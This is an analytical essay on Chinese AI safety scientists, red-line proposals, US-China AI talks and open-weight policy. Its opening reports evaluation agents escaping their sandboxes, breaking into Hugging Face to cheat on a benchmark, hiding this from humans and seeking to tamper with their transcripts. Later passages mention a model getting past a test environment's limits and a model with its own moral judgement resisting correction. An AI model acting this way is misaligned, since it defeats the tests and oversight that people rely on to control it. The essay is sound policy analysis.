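This can be checked against two investigations published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by METR and Redwood Research, two American groups that study AI safety. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, summarised both. OpenAI's researchers had about 1,200 agents work on a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, in which some tasks were impossible. Agents left one another notes, escaped their isolated environments and reached the open internet. Fortune (2026) reported that they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. None of them alerted a human, and METR found that at least a fifth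 were interested in tampering with their own transcripts.

| Beijing red line | Did the July incident cross it? |
|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | Apparently not |
| Unduly increasing its own power or influence | Arguably: agents took access that nobody had given them, though as a means to finish a task |
| Substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | No |
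| Being able to carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack by itself | Probably: the attack was real, the harm limited |
| Being able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently | Doubtful: agents hid what they were doing, but investigators found out |

Zhang Hongjiang's remark is therefore reasonable, and the line on cyberattacks supports it best. That line concerns what a system can do, so regulators can apply it before a ruinous attack happens. The line on power is much harder to use, because people can argue indefinitely about what "unduly" means. Experts quoted by Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* say the models may also have passed a limit that OpenAI had set for itself.

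The Oxford signatories wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with every copy of it. One of the two models in the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on public sale. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to withdraw its most powerful public model over an attack that did limited damage. A regulator might hesitate to order this, especially if the wording of the red line was ambiguous.

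More precise tests would help. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that pairs red lines with early warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception. An early warning gives a developer time to act before the only remaining choice is whether to shut a model down. An accompanying technical report gives results for 18 leading models checked against both the red lines and the indicators.

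### The London statement

In April 2026 the IDAIS scientists concentrated on misuse. Their warning about cyberattacks covers one year, ending in April 2027. They judged that "some damage is now likely" because preparation had fallen behind. They expected the same trend in biology, but more slowly. Within two years, frontier models had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at designing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab.

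AIR published the statement in English and in an official Chinese translation, and the two differ on how much is at stake. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Evidently nobody calculated either set of figures with much care, and both are best read as emphasis.

The signatories wanted governments and companies to agree on levels of cyber capability at which a model must undergo testing before release. If the tests showed a danger, the developer would delay the release. They wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", so that a company could not drop the rule when a competitor moved ahead. They left the thresholds to be negotiated.

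During a delay, the developer would let vetted security teams use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. This time matters far more for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can still check users' identities, watch for misuse and cut people off after release, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model once others have downloaded it.

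The scientists also proposed that developers of open-weight models remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Users can often stop a model from refusing harmful requests by training it a little further, but they would have to supply missing knowledge themselves. The signatories did not expect this precaution to work for long, but they hoped it would slow the spread of dangerous abilities while researchers develop stronger safeguards.

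Zhang Ya-Qin's 2025 editorial is enthusiastic about open source, but he also signed these proposals, which would delay the release of the most capable open models. The two positions are compatible because most open models would fall below any sensible threshold.

The statement's proposals would also partly address Xue's problem of common ignorance. The scientists wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate frontier models. In biology, regulators would have early access to potentially dangerous systems, so developers would not be the only ones judging them. Officials would then know more about the models they regulate, but they would still need to write the rules faster than Xue thinks they usually do.

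None of this would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an evaluation. Tests before release protect the public from a finished product, but a test can be dangerous if the model can break out of it. The Oxford signatories had come closer to covering this case, because they wanted developers of the most advanced models to show regulators during training that their systems would not cross a red line.

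### A ban on superintelligence and a conscience for machines

Yao has endorsed a stricter demand than any in the five statements. In October 2025 he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, according to DIGITIMES. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that the signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

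The Oxford proposals would let a developer go ahead once it satisfied its regulator, while the 2025 statement would make it wait for broad scientific agreement and public approval. The statement's requirement fits Yao's view that deception is hard to rule out. If no test can settle whether a model is deceiving people, one company's good results should not be enough to let it build a superintelligence.

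Zeng Yi told the Beijing forum in July 2026 that scattered defences cannot cover every risk, China News Service reported. He proposed a cognitive architecture, meaning a basic design for how a system thinks, that would let a model perceive itself, take another's point of view and experience empathy. He expects a model with these abilities to form its own moral judgements, and he would combine this approach with outside governance.

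Training AI systems in moral judgement is attractive because rules only cover situations that somebody foresaw, while a system with sound judgement might behave well in new ones. The main objection is that people would have trouble telling whether the training had worked. A model could understand people without caring about them, as a con artist does, and still give all the right answers. Better training in perspective-taking would make such a model more convincing.

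A machine with its own moral judgement might also disagree with the people in charge of it. If it were confident that it was right, it could resist correction for reasons it thought were good. Zeng also advises that people should never let AI make their decisions, which would limit the damage but also give the machine less opportunity to use its moral judgement.

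## Cooperation with other states and influence at home

The six cannot impose any of these rules themselves. They have to persuade people who can, and they go about it in different ways.

### Routes to people in power

Zhang Ya-Qin and Yao rely mostly on scientists' dialogues. Participants at IDAIS don't represent governments, so they can agree on demanding wording, but governments don't have to respond. Both men also have other routes to influence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names Zhang as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of Britain's 2023 AI summit. Yao received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024. At that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that people were creating a more powerful species and would "be eliminated" if they did nothing.

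Xue has the most direct access to the government. Besides advising the State Council, he chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. He was also the lead drafter of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later, the IDAIS scientists used the same phrase in the title of their Venice statement.

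Zeng has worked through the United Nations, Beijing's preferred venue for AI diplomacy. In his July 2026 interview with the People's Daily, Xue said the UN matters even though it cannot compel anyone, because a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure faces moral condemnation. A company deciding whether to release a model has less reason to worry about such condemnation.

### Xue and Zeng on Capitol Hill

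US Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue and Zeng to speak on a public panel in Washington with the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. The two Chinese speakers joined online on the evening of 29 April 2026, Washington time, which was the morning of 30 April in Beijing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported.

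Xue told Sanders that international efforts on AI risk were fragmented and not effective enough, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He gave three reasons: nobody can foresee all the risks, technology changes faster than governance, and geopolitics keeps the main AI powers apart. He described China's own approach as "learning by doing", in line with the agile governance he had recommended in 2024. Officials accept that early rules will have gaps, try to work with companies, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. This approach suits correctable mistakes, but it is riskier for loss of control, where the first serious failure might be irreversible.

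He also rejected the idea of an AI race between the two countries and proposed that they find "safe zones" for cooperation, including AI safety. In its account, his own institute, I-AIIG, specifies mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk.

Zeng was more alarmed. He indicated that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported the statement against building superintelligence, which Yao also signed. He said there was still no scientific evidence that anyone could keep such a system safe, and no practical way to do it. He warned that handing decisions to AI was dangerous and that people might not see when and how to intervene.

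He based his claim that nobody can build a provably safe AI on the work of the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, but their results don't support a claim that strong. They show that no general method can settle certain questions for every possible system, but they don't rule out proving that a particular system has a certain property. In practice, though, nobody knows how to do this for the overall behaviour of a large model.

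Zeng disagreed with Krueger about the long-term future. He thought a superintelligence could turn out "super altruistic", especially if people set an example by treating animals better. He also said there was no reason to let AI control nuclear weapons, and that governments now needed concrete measures more than further consensus.

The panel had a hostile reception. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, and Fox News called the guests "Chinese AI governance officials". According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump and Xi could meet, surely scientists could too. The closeness to the government that gives Xue access in Beijing also makes him easier to dismiss in Washington.

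### The dialogue between the two governments

Within months, Bessent himself was announcing AI talks with China. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold the talks. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

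Beijing was willing to discuss AI risks but not to slow AI development. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, over an essay on AI's dangers, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). Amodei had proposed a worldwide "pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. An industry analyst told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

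During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", as Lee noted, while Xinhua called it one on AI. Neither side agreed to slow anything down, and Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

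On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and that China's short record of the meeting gave little further detail. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the end of November, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

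Some of this resembles what the Chinese experts wanted. Xue had proposed cooperation on safety, the Venice signatories had wanted states to prepare for emergencies, and Zeng had argued for human control of weapons. But governments have their own reasons for wanting hotlines and human control of weapons. Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have announced nothing on the scientists' more demanding proposals, such as compulsory tests before release and red lines that outsiders can verify.

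### CnAISDA, a network without an agency

Xue, Yao and Zeng share a platform in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted in February 2025 at a side event that Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted as part of the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to late 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute at BAAI's conference in June 2024, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role.

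CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. The government did not create a new agency or choose a single institution for the role. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent the interests of industry.

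The British institute began with a budget of £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. After the 2025 World AI Conference, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described CnAISDA as having no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. The word "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

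AI Frontiers names seven leaders: Yao, Xue, Zeng, the former diplomat Fu Ying, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of a state telecommunications research academy and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. Zhang Ya-Qin is not among them, and Singer and colleagues mention him only for his part in the International AI Safety Report. AIR researchers may take part through Tsinghua, since AIR belongs to the university and CnAISDA has its address and telephone number there, but there is no clear sign that Zhang or AIR has a formal role.

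### Have they influenced official policy?

Chinese officials increasingly write about AI risk as these scientists do. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the change through successive editions of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees. The table lists each edition alongside what the experts were doing at the time.

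| Date | Experts | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Xue's advisory body calls for AI to remain always under human control | The science ministry publishes the norms |
| March 2024 | IDAIS red lines in Beijing cover self-copying and power-seeking | |
| September 2024 | | First framework: future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA begins | |
| April 2025 | | Politburo study session calls for risk warning and emergency response |
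| September 2025 | | Second framework adds a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control |
| July 2026 | | Xi says AI should "always remain under human control" |

CnAISDA launched five months after the first framework came out, so it cannot be the source of the framework's ideas. IDAIS might be, because the framework repeats two dangers, self-replication and power-seeking, from the Beijing red lines of six months earlier. Xi's phrase also closely matches the one that Xue's committee used in 2021. These similarities are the best evidence that the experts supplied the ideas, but they aren't conclusive. Both dangers were familiar topics in AI safety by 2024, and any official could have read about them elsewhere.

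The 2026 edition also covers the risk of losing control and biological risks, according to Lee. Zhou Bowen reportedly chairs the safety group of the standards body behind the frameworks. If so, a leader of CnAISDA can help write the standards as well as recommend them. But he isn't one of the six, and officials may have picked him because his laboratory already tests models for dangerous abilities.

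In mid-November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The reasoning, given in a shorter article on *Qiushi*'s website, is that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might develop goals people did not expect during an "intelligence explosion".

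A companion article on the same site, however, recommends starting international cooperation with low-sensitivity topics, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The list does not include AI safety, which Xue had proposed as a safe zone.

Officials could have reached their views without any of the six, because the Party has its own reasons to control a technology that spreads information. Lee describes the main Chinese debate as one between control and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC favor control, while the economic planning and industry ministries favor speed and plan for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee finds that the people who worry about frontier risks have far less authority than either side.

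Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has fears of his own about AI. His September 2026 essay began with political security and the danger that a faked recording of a senior leader could cause unrest. He also worried that American models could be used against China's critical infrastructure. He wanted better monitoring and stronger Party leadership, but not slower development.

Events may also have persuaded officials, even those who had never heard of IDAIS. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 was public, and in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

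Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to have a place in global discussions. They also believe that the organization's leaders are genuinely concerned about AI risk and may be influencing China's leadership. Both can be true, because a government may promote sincere people when their views are useful to it.

Agreement on words is therefore a poor test of influence. A better test is whether officials adopt measures that the scientists want and that burden ministries or companies. One modest example is the guidelines that the CAC and other departments issued in May 2026, which require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and which leave the final decision to the user. These requirements are close to Zeng's view of how people lose control, though a regulator might want the same safeguards after an ordinary software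 failure.

Chinese companies have disclosed little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

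Companies may have tested models privately, and the total includes models from 2021, when few people expected such results. The count of releases also gives a minor update the same weight as a frontier model. Even so, it is strong evidence that the experts have not made publication normal. Voluntary promises have also had mixed success. DeepSeek was one of the seventeen companies that made the December 2024 pledge, but it was absent from the second round that CnAISDA organised in July 2025.

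### Open-weight models

Open-weight release is a harder test of the scientists' influence, because their caution here conflicts with industrial policy. Xi's July 2026 speech supported open source, and Xinhua's commentary on it encourages both openness and sharing and systems for risk warning and emergency response. In September, a commentary by Zhou Li presented the open weights of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as a Chinese strength because anyone can run the models on their own servers and they cost a fraction of the price of comparable American models.

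When CnAISDA began, Fu Ying also made a safety argument for openness. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. The July incident gave her argument some support. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Her argument works best for faults that people can fix after release. It is weaker for a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because nobody can recall released copies. CnAISDA's founding document calls for the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models, which would be very difficult with open weights.

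Xue did not discuss open weights in his People's Daily interview around the July 2026 World AI Conference, but some of his remarks are relevant to them. He wanted countries in the Global South to use AI that they could not afford to build, and free models are an obvious way to do that. He also said that society should not simply be "pushed along by companies developing large AI models", and a company that publishes a powerful model's weights makes the decision to release it on everyone's behalf.

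Zhang Ya-Qin's enthusiasm for open source fits easily with the London proposals as long as few open models are dangerous, but that may change. Zhou Li appears to say that GLM-5.3 has the world's top score on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A high score does not prove that the model can carry out a serious attack, but it would call for further testing under the London proposals. If a Chinese regulator ordered a company to hold back such a model, that would be much better evidence of the scientists' influence than another official warning about loss of control.
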